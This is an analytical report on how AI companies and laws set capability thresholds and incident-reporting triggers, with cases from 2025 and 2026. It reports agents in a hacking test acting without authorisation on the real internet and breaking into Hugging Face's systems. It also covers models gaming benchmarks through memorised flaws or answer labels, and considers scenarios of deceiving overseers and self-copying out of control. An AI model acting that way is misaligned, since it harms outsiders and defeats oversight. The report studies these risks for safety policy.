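METR proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside question sets for each release. If a model is released just after one trial begins, the next could be up to six months away, and publishing its results would take about eight more months if the timing matches the first trial's. Practice and early access to the results could shorten this delay. METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly undo by tightening the safeguards on a model it still hosts, and it does not work for models whose weights anyone can download.

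### Limit evals

Karnofsky coined the term "limit evals" for the hardest tests of a dangerous ability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A limit eval for biological weapons might require the model to guide an amateur through an entire harmless project that is as difficult as making the weapon. The 2025 trial came close to this, but it broke the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them.

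A model that passed a limit eval might still be harmless in practice, since real attackers face obstacles that a controlled setting leaves out. But no harder practical test would be left to settle the question, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the tripwire capability and adopt even burdensome safeguards. Failing the eval is the best available reassurance, provided the participants had enough time and knew how to use the model.

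A limit eval can be useful even if nobody runs it. A description of a specific project, with a specific kind of participant and budget, leaves much less room for argument than a phrase such as "meaningfully improved assistance". The description also gives the designers of rule-out tests a definite task to work backward from.

Some capabilities take more time and money to test than others. To test persuasion, researchers could randomly show volunteers either traditional campaign material or an AI system's arguments and compare the cost per changed vote. Karnofsky expects this test to be fairly cheap and quick. To test cyber attacks, experts could use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to be targets. Testing a model's ability to do AI research is slower, because some projects need months and a large computing budget before anyone can tell whether they worked.

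Karnofsky also suggests a trial in which a human expert, instead of a model, advises the novices. Researchers could run it before an AI adviser of expert quality exists, to learn how much one could add. Few other methods can test in advance whether a tripwire is in the right place. If novices fail even with an expert's help, expert-level advice may be a poor choice of tripwire. If they succeed often, developers have reason to act on weaker signs.

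### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" begins when models pass the rule-out tests and ends only when a slower test shows that they are dangerous.

Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 (the set it calls ASL-3), saying it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Nine months later, after one laboratory trial, it still had no clear answer.

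The same uncertainty has since arisen about more skilled users. In September 2026, WDBO, a radio station, quoted a report in which Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. For current models, Anthropic said, "the evidence is no longer certain."

In this zone, whether the safeguard applies depends on how the trigger is worded. The trigger can require the safeguard once the company can no longer show that the model lacks the ability, or only once tests show that the model has it. The first version takes effect as soon as the rule-out tests stop working, while the second may have to wait for a trial that ends after the model has been replaced. For biology and novices, the difference was at least nine months, as long as the entire delay in the previous section's worked example. A company with a product to release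 has an obvious reason to prefer the second wording.

A fair objection to the first is that tests can stop being informative while models are still harmless. The 2025 trial, which included Claude Opus 4, suggests that the models of that time gave novices little help, so Anthropic's precaution may have been unnecessary in hindsight. Anthropic says the safeguards placed a reasonable burden on its operations, but it doubts this will be true at higher levels, where one company may be unable to provide some protections alone.

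Developers can partly get round this by following METR's recommendation to decide separately when to start building a safeguard and when it has to be working. Losing the ability to rule out danger is a good enough reason to start building, and to switch on any protection that imposes little burden. Where a single attack could cause irreversible catastrophe, that loss should also be enough to require the full safeguard.

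### Why a test can lag the ability it measures

A test measures what the testers got out of a model, which may be less than the model can do. The difference is called the elicitation gap. In the 2025 trial, participants had four hours of training in using AI. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photo of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

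Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Perhaps the models couldn't help much, or perhaps few participants knew what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, which at least partly supports the second explanation. An attacker who learned to write better prompts could have got more from the same models than the average volunteer did, and newer models require less skill.

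A model's abilities can also grow after it is tested. METR points out that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a released model more useful. According to Hong and colleagues, biology systems such as Biomni Lab have used specialised training since the trial to make far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. A developer that tests only its new models will miss such gains, so it should also retest the models already in use. If the weights are public, others can keep training the model, and the developer can't withdraw it even if a retest shows that it has become dangerous.

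Finally, there may be little time to test a model before people start using it. METR says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing training and the planned release, and internal use can start even earlier. Only question sets and short automated tasks are quick enough to run before internal use begins. A trigger meant to prevent misuse or sabotage inside the company must therefore rely on these weaker kinds of evidence, and needs a larger buffer to compensate.

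Models that suspect they are being tested, or that underperform on tests, make all of these scores less reliable.

### Judging whether a test leads or lags

The first two questions below are about whether a result can arrive in time, and the rest are about whether it is reliable.

1. Who could cause the harm, and when do they first get access? Staff and thieves may get it well before the public does.
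2. When will the result be ready, counting recruitment and analysis? If a newer model will be in use by then, the developer needs a reason to think that the result applies to it.
3. Do any current models still fail? If even models that nobody considers dangerous pass, the test can neither reassure anyone nor sensibly fire a trigger.
4. How large an effect could the test have missed? A trial that would overlook a doubling of the odds two times in three cannot rule one out.
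5. Did the testers have the hours, tools and skill that a serious attacker would have, and did they switch off the model's refusals?
6. Does the commitment say what happens if the result is unclear? If it is silent, the safeguard will probably wait for certainty.
7. When does the result expire? New tools, further training or a new version of the model should each prompt a retest, and there should be a fixed date in case nobody notices them.

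## When AI companies declared a threshold reached, 2025 to 2026

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have declared several times that a model had reached one of their capability thresholds, or that they could no longer rule this out. In the table, a declaration is early if the safeguards were working before anyone likely to cause the harm could use a model with the dangerous ability, and late otherwise.

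| Date | Declaration | Public release | Safeguards at the time | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Same month | In place | Probably early |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry | Same day | In place | Probably early |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity | Same month | In place, strengthened since | Unsettled |
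| 6 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | 3 September | Missing from some internal work | Early for the public, late inside OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Anthropic tells investors it has met its AI research threshold | Not tied to one model | Regular risk reports | Unsettled |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement | Same day | Extra monitoring | Unsettled |

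"High" and "Critical" are OpenAI's two levels. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

### Biology in 2025

Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 safeguards well before it needed them. In October 2024, it published a plan for four layers of protection against misuse: access rules for different customers, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower automated review, and a procedure for patching jailbreaks. It activated the safeguards about seven months later. Because most of the work was already done, the company could activate them while unsure whether the model required them, without delaying the model for long. Anthropic later counted this among the policy's successes because the requirement had pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers.

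The protection against theft was weaker than the original policy implied. On 14 May 2025, shortly before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended this exemption to sophisticated insiders in general. The exemption covers some of the people who could do harm earliest, though Anthropic called the revision minor and probably no company can stop every determined employee.

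OpenAI reached a similar point about two months after Anthropic. In June 2025, it announced preparations because its models were approaching the High level in biology. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company then treated that product as High when it launched in July and activated the safeguards.

The two companies' definitions hardly explain the gap, since Anthropic's concerns people with basic scientific training and OpenAI's concerns novices. ChatGPT agent belonged to the same family as o3, which had beaten most expert virologists earlier in the year, yet OpenAI had not treated o3 as High. The agent's added tools for browsing the web and running code may have enabled it to reach the threshold when o3 had not, or OpenAI may have wanted stronger evidence than Anthropic did. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a test and a pass mark that both companies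 accept.

The delay probably did little harm. That summer's laboratory trial found no large benefit to novices given models from both companies, so the table lists both declarations as probably early.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the company's most detailed account of how it tests for the High level in biology. The pass marks come from human experts' scores.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
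|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed two tests, and passed a third, on tacit knowledge, only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. That adjustment makes sense, because a refusal shows what the model is willing to do rather than what it is able to do, and an attacker may find a way round it. The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions, so Astra answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got six wrong. The adjustment doesn't decide the result, because Astra still scores 86 percent if the refusals are left out.

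OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says that laboratory studies may eventually change it. The company is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because they may no longer distinguish between models. The High level in biology works more like a standing rule for OpenAI's leading models than like a tripwire. It keeps the safeguards on, but another High rating does not indicate that the danger has grown.

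### Google DeepMind's alert levels

Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each critical level to distinguish models that are close to dangerous from those that are dangerous. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert level for cyber attacks. The company had not concluded that the model had reached the critical level, but it thought a version released in the following months might, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

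An alert is easier to declare than a critical level, because the company doesn't have to say that its product is dangerous. It serves as the buffer in the earlier calculation. But alerts make it hard to compare labels across companies. OpenAI may rate a model High because it cannot rule out the danger, while Google DeepMind might record only an alert for an equally capable model. Anyone counting how many models have "reached a threshold" at each company would then mistake a difference in wording for a difference in ability.

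### Astra and the Critical level in cybersecurity

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, met the threshold. It announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that by 1 September the company believed Astra met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome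 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The period of doubt lasted less than four weeks, compared with at least nine months for Anthropic's doubt about biology. The decisive test was also much easier to run than in biology. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

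These tests come close to Karnofsky's limit evals, and they took days, while the biology trial took months. Nobody had to recruit novices or wait for cells to grow, and there is little room for argument about whether an attack worked.

The quick benchmarks were less useful. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, in which a model builds attacks from known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw it had memorized. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 newer flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

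Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, gave more mixed results. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but the company describes only two such successes by its own staff in any detail. OpenAI could have made a case for delaying the declaration, so it deserves some credit for not doing so.

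The declaration came four weeks before the release, which was early with regard to attackers outside the company but late for internal use. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for internal use at this level, and Astra had its dangerous abilities before anyone had finished measuring them. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements, so some such work must already have been under way.

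Some weeks earlier, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had never rated an earlier model Critical. A model below the Critical level had therefore done something that the safeguards for Critical models are partly meant to prevent. The threshold may be too high to guard against unauthorised actions by the model itself.

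The incident also makes it harder to judge how much the capability trigger achieved. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, and tightened its controls on training and testing. The doubts about Astra then led it to go further. OpenAI cited both the incident and those doubts on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. So some of the safeguards were ready in September because an accident had already prompted OpenAI to build them.

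Counted as before, the total delay was about a month: a few days of measurement, an overnight decision and four weeks of building safeguards. This was much shorter than the nine months in the worked example, mainly because OpenAI had been adding to its cyber safeguards since February, when it first deployed a model that it treated as High. OpenAI also delayed some large training runs for future versions of Astra, one of them until 28 August, so those versions were not improving at full speed while it built the safeguards.

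OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough by release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests disguised by jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers might still have stopped the 8.5 percent that got past Astra. OpenAI concedes that its monitor for unauthorised actions may miss some of them, and that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

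Restricting access probably adds more protection. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, compared with 92 percent under the access that OpenAI gives approved defenders.

The February declaration is harder to judge. OpenAI has since retired the two tests it used to assess the High level in cybersecurity, because models now do too well on them. Nobody ran a trial like the one in biology, so there is no independent estimate of when OpenAI's models first reached that level.

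### Two burdens of proof at one company

In cybersecurity, OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It applied a different rule in biology, where the Critical level covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI ran four biology tests, found every score below the pass mark, and concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical.

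In the four biology tests, the model predicts experimental results, such as how well altered versions of a harmless virus will package their genes. Astra scored 0.528 on the gene-packaging test, against a pass mark of 0.600. It fell further short on the other three. For example, it scored 0.45 against a pass mark of 0.75 on predicting which animals' cells some newly found bat coronaviruses could enter.

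Those three tests are new. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts about the tests' pass marks and says they were difficult to set. The tests are also several steps away from designing a pathogen, so low scores are reassuring only if a model that could design one would also predict these results well. OpenAI has a reasonable argument that such a model would, but it hasn't proved this.

The tests may also contain mistakes. OpenAI recently retired an older test in which a model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target. Some early versions of the model worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test's software.

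The scores support the view that Astra is probably below the Critical level in biology, but they do much less to rule out that it has reached that level. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of these documents, likewise doubted that the next models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not confident that they didn't (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Under the rule that OpenAI used for cybersecurity in August, that much uncertainty could have been enough to trigger the safeguards.

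### Automated AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own, and what the company had done about them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to avoid the measurement problem, because showing that one model is stronger than another is much easier than showing that a model can replace a junior researcher. The approach suits a response that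 takes as little work as a report, but a company would be less willing to promise a burdensome safeguard for every improvement.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and set the new threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In April, it clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not the productivity of its researchers. The two can differ because researchers who work twice as fast may not make twice the progress if they have to wait for computing power.

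When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold, it was answering a different question than in February, so the two statements can't show when its models crossed a fixed line. The November statement was based on a forecast and could have come before the company crossed the line, although Cotra thought it already had.

OpenAI measures how well a model performs particular research tasks. In September, Astra fixed 78 percent of 41 real bugs that had each taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. This was below the pass mark, and OpenAI rated the model below High in AI self-improvement. On 17 November, 75 days after Astra's release, OpenAI launched two successors and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It rated one successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, High and the other, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*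 (2026) reported.

OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it was "deploying externally". That wording leaves open whether an internal model reached the level earlier. The main danger from automated research arises inside the company, where the research happens, so a declaration on the day of public release could be weeks or months late. OpenAI added monitoring and checks on the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for declaring the threshold openly but did not expect those steps to be enough in the situations where they would matter most.

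A model could also meet one company's threshold but not the other's. A model that debugs code very well at a company short of computing power might pass OpenAI's tests but hardly change the overall pace of progress, and so not meet Anthropic's threshold. The reverse could happen if a company got large gains from running thousands of copies of a model that is only fairly good at each task. The two thresholds are therefore not equivalent, even though both companies reported crossing theirs in November.

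### Triggers that bind one company at a time

OpenAI's declaration about Astra obliged only OpenAI to act. Other companies may not have a comparable threshold. The changes Anthropic logged between October 2024 and May 2026 include new or revised thresholds for weapons and AI research, but none for cyber attacks. A model as good at hacking as Astra might therefore not trigger any threshold in Anthropic's policy, although the company could still choose to restrict it.

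METR's count showed that some developers' published policies contain no capability trigger. A developer without a published policy has made no promise that outsiders can check.

Models with downloadable weights are harder to protect. Nearly all the protections described above depend on the company running the model on its own computers, where it can screen requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can switch off such screening and retrain the model to stop refusing. A trigger for these models is therefore useful only before release, and the only reliable response is to withhold the weights. Open releases also limit what a careful company can achieve. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, for example, keep its abilities from attackers only until another developer releases the weights of a model that can do the same.

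Anthropic had hoped that each threshold crossing would help it persuade other developers and governments to act. In February 2026, it reported that this had mostly not happened and that governments had moved slowly. To show how heavily the higher levels might depend on governments, it quoted a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require government help. A company could therefore declare a high threshold reached on time and still have no adequate response available.

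Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these are symptoms of one problem. The companies' triggers are clear, but each is internal to one company and tied to one type of hazard. Mengesha gives the examples of a cyber attack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems and a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself further. No existing policy has an explicit trigger or response plan for such cases, so the people who would have to work together might first talk to each other during the emergency.

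None of these triggers responds to the total risk from all companies. To take invented numbers, suppose five developers each have a model just below a threshold, and each model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10 percent. Yet every company could truthfully report that its own risk was tolerable, and no trigger would fire.

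Mengesha notes that Anthropic included a clause allowing it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. This is understandable, because restrictions at one company prevent less harm when a rival offers the same capability without any. But if several companies adopted the clause, one careless developer could lead all of them to lower their safeguards.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for a set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would make the participant act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts, and participants that failed to act might forfeit a bond. Precedents in other fields include the requirement that countries report certain disease outbreaks within fixed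 times and the scale that nuclear authorities share for classifying accidents.

The argument draws on experiments modelled on climate negotiations. When players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to each player's doubt that the others would act. A registry could reduce that doubt, but it would not show where the dangerous level is, and Mengesha concedes that companies gain from keeping their intentions vague. The registry would also need at least one scenario about the industry as a whole, with someone responsible for measuring it. Otherwise it would only collect the same separate triggers in one place.

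OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for all the leading developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary published on 1 December. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold.

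A developer can calculate perplexity while a model is still training, so it could give warning before internal use begins. But companies' scores are comparable only if they use the same text and none of their models has seen it in training. A better score also doesn't show whether a model can break into a browser or help someone make a weapon. The companies would still need the "other tests", and would have to agree on what counts as passing. OpenAI has not specified the level of the threshold.

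## Incident reports as triggers

California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover the reporting of serious AI incidents to governments. Under all three, the reporting period starts only once the developer knows, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. Only the European code makes an incident a reason to reassess the model.

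### What developers must report

California's law has applied since January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A developer loses control of a model, and the model causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The law means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
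- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three are lagging indicators because the harm must already have occurred. Only deception is reportable before anyone is harmed, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer has to decide what qualifies.

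A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Office must review the report and may forward it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The state need not investigate, and the report does not by itself oblige the developer to change or withdraw the model.

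A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has one indirect obligation, which is to publish how it responds to critical safety incidents and then comply with what it has published. If its framework promises to suspend a model after an incident, breaking that promise could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, but the developer decides what to promise. The penalty for failing to report incidents also applies only to these large developers, although smaller developers training equally large models must report them too.

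New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is not yet in force: Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. The text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's four definitions but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours run from the moment the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The second condition is useful because a developer cannot put off the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must review the reports, but again no further action has to follow. (A later bill in the New York State Senate would have the office consider past incidents when it updates safety regulations.)

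The European code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding, and developers that reject the code must show in some other way that they comply. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines according to the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
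- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report within 60 days. The final report must include the root cause, which the first report can omit.

The code also requires each developer to give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" arguing that a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must revise the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an event has materially undermined the argument, and the code gives serious incidents and near misses as examples of such grounds. The revision requires a full new risk assessment, which could lead to new safeguards. However, the developer judges whether the argument still holds, and the only deadline for an unplanned revision is "a reasonable amount of time."

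| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, under a binding law |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Clock starts | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | Not reportable in itself | Not reportable in itself | Report within 5 days |
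| Duty beyond reporting | Only what the developer's framework promises | Only what the developer's framework promises | Reassess the model if the case for its safety no longer holds |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An incident may persuade the Commission to use these powers, but the code does not make that automatic. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the code leaves the criteria for reporting a serious incident unclear, which gives developers some leeway over whether and when the reporting period starts.

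### How the delays add up in one case

In late July 2026, AI agents being tested took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the open internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set them a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the investigation found no resulting harm.

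| Date | What happened | Days since the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | The unauthorised actions begin | 0 |
| 28 July | Security staff notice, and the runs end within an hour | 3 |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its report | 10 |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish analyses of the causes | 90 |

Discovery took three days and depended partly on luck. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, but its general security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that had used an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. Three days is long enough for irreversible harm, such as the theft of model weights.

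Attribution was quick because AISI was running the agents itself and could read their logs. It is usually much harder. A person who gets a message from a fake account can't easily tell that an AI system wrote it, let alone which one. The European deadlines start only when a developer knows that its model was involved, so they don't shorten the delay before attribution, which may be the longest.

The evidence may also disappear in the meantime. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the European Commission's concern that by the time a company learns of an incident, the early signs of it are scattered and easily overwritten. The Commission therefore wants developers to keep continuous records before anything goes wrong.

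AISI published a week later, by choice. It is not clear that either American law would have required a report, because AISI is not a developer, nobody was hurt, and the agents' deception was aimed mainly at outsiders, not at the companies that made them. If California's law had applied, the state could have received a confidential report as late as 12 August, and the public might have learned of it only from an anonymous summary in 2027.

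The causes took longest to establish. AISI (2026) published its analysis on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nearly three months after the event. But AISI had stopped the runs and disabled internal access to its most capable models without waiting for an explanation. A commitment can do the same by making an incident trigger an immediate, temporary restriction and leaving permanent changes until the cause is known.

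The ten days from first action to publication understate the incident report's lag relative to the biology trial's eight months, because the danger did not begin on 25 July. The models could presumably have behaved this way earlier, in some other test with open internet access. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of such access for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Nobody can calculate the full lag until that audit is complete, and it may remain unknown afterwards.

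### Why counts mislead

Suppose a commitment takes effect when the number of reported incidents passes a threshold. That number equals the number of incidents that occur, multiplied by the share that are detected and the share of detected incidents that are reported.

In an invented example, 100 incidents occur in the first year. Monitoring catches 20 percent of them and staff report half of those, which makes 10 reports. The next year only 80 incidents occur, but better monitoring catches 40 percent and staff report three quarters of those, which makes 24 reports. Reports have more than doubled although incidents have fallen by a fifth. Reports can just as easily fall while incidents rise, so a company that cuts its monitoring will seem to become safer.

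A rising count of software vulnerabilities would be just as hard to interpret. In another invented example, researchers record 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, mainly because AI tools have made searching easier. Many of the extra flaws could have been in the software for years, and recording them gives maintainers a chance to fix them. A trigger set at a doubling of the count would fire largely because search tools had improved.

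Now suppose that attackers exploit 1 percent of the recorded flaws in both years. A trigger based on that share would not fire, even though the number of exploited flaws would rise from 500 to 1,000. If attackers had ignored all the extra discoveries, the share would have halved. Better detection of attacks might explain some of the increase, but it would still be too large to dismiss. The number of recorded flaws, the share exploited and the number exploited come from the same data, and a trigger based on the wrong one could produce a false alarm or a miss.

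Two honest organisations could report different numbers of incidents for the same events, because they can choose what to count as one incident. AISI describes July's events as one incident, but they involved 10 test runs and 19 actions, so another organisation could record 19. The European code also lets a developer put several similar incidents into one report if they happen within the same reporting period.

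### Near misses as early warnings

Incident reports can still give early warning if they cover events that did little or no harm. Minor events are more common than disasters, so a change in their rate shows up sooner.

Suppose a company normally has four near misses a month and one serious accident a year, and both rates double. After three months it will have had about 24 near misses instead of 12. Chance alone would produce that many about once in 700 such quarters, so the company has good reason to think something has changed. Over the same three months, there is still a 61 percent chance that it will have had no serious accident at all. A trigger that counts only serious accidents would probably not have moved. (The calculation assumes that events are independent and that reporting hasn't changed.)

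Some evidence suggests that minor misbehaviour by AI models precedes serious incidents. In a review of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard signs that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. The company had described milder forms of both behaviours in the system cards, or safety documents, for earlier models. Someone tracking those milder cases might have anticipated the later incidents.

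Minor oddities are easier to recognize as warnings in hindsight. Nobody has published a count of the ones in system cards that led to nothing, so we can't tell how reliable they are as warnings. Near misses also predict only the accidents that share their causes, and the low rate of minor injuries at BP's Texas City refinery did not reflect the risk of the explosion there in 2005.

The Hugging Face break-in is a better example of a warning that someone acted on, because OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, and those controls helped it prepare for Astra, a stronger model.

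In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that testers treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Developers may be tempted to dismiss such behaviour, especially if the model seemed to think that nothing was real. To examine this excuse, the researchers recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5, the Anthropic model behind most of the unauthorised actions, often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

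California's exclusion for tests that try to provoke deception discards some of this evidence. The exclusion is defensible because a developer that had to file a formal report after every successful test might run fewer of them. A simple, separate log of near misses would preserve the evidence without the burden of formal reports.

### What a useful reporting scheme needs

The threshold for recording an event has to be low. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines a near miss as any situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. This definition is broad enough, but two companies could apply it very differently. A list of observable events would be easier to follow: an agent uses a password nobody gave it, contacts an outsider without instructions, or alters a record of its own actions. A low threshold produces many trivial reports, so the scheme needs staff who can sort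 them.

The scheme also needs to record the number of occasions on which an incident could have occurred. In July, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). These rates are much more informative than the counts alone, but they are poor estimates of how either model would behave elsewhere. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent think it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope.

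Incident reports in California must include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require them to include how many times the model ran or how closely anyone was monitoring it. Without that information, the state can't tell whether a rise in reports comes from more dangerous models, more use or better monitoring. European reports must include patterns found in monitoring after release, which may cover near misses, but the code does not explicitly require the number of runs either.

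People who report problems need protection. California forbids developers from retaliating against employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But these provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

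Companies have reasons not to report incidents. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is not sure this will hold in practice. Both American laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, which should make companies more candid but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reports are complete.

Finally, the scheme has to specify who acts on a report and what they do. Mengesha and colleagues note that incident databases sort failures by cause and harm, not by remedy. They suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented computers today, then asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to shut the model down. A faster report will not help much if nobody can answer these questions.

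A commitment with a named response might read: "If an agent acts against an outside system without permission, the head of security cuts off internet access for every agent running that model within one hour. Access returns only after an independent reviewer has approved the fix." One event is enough to trigger this response, without proof that a catastrophe is near. That is appropriate when the response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. A more disruptive response, such as withdrawing a model from the market, would need either a more serious event or a rising rate of minor ones.

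### California's first year

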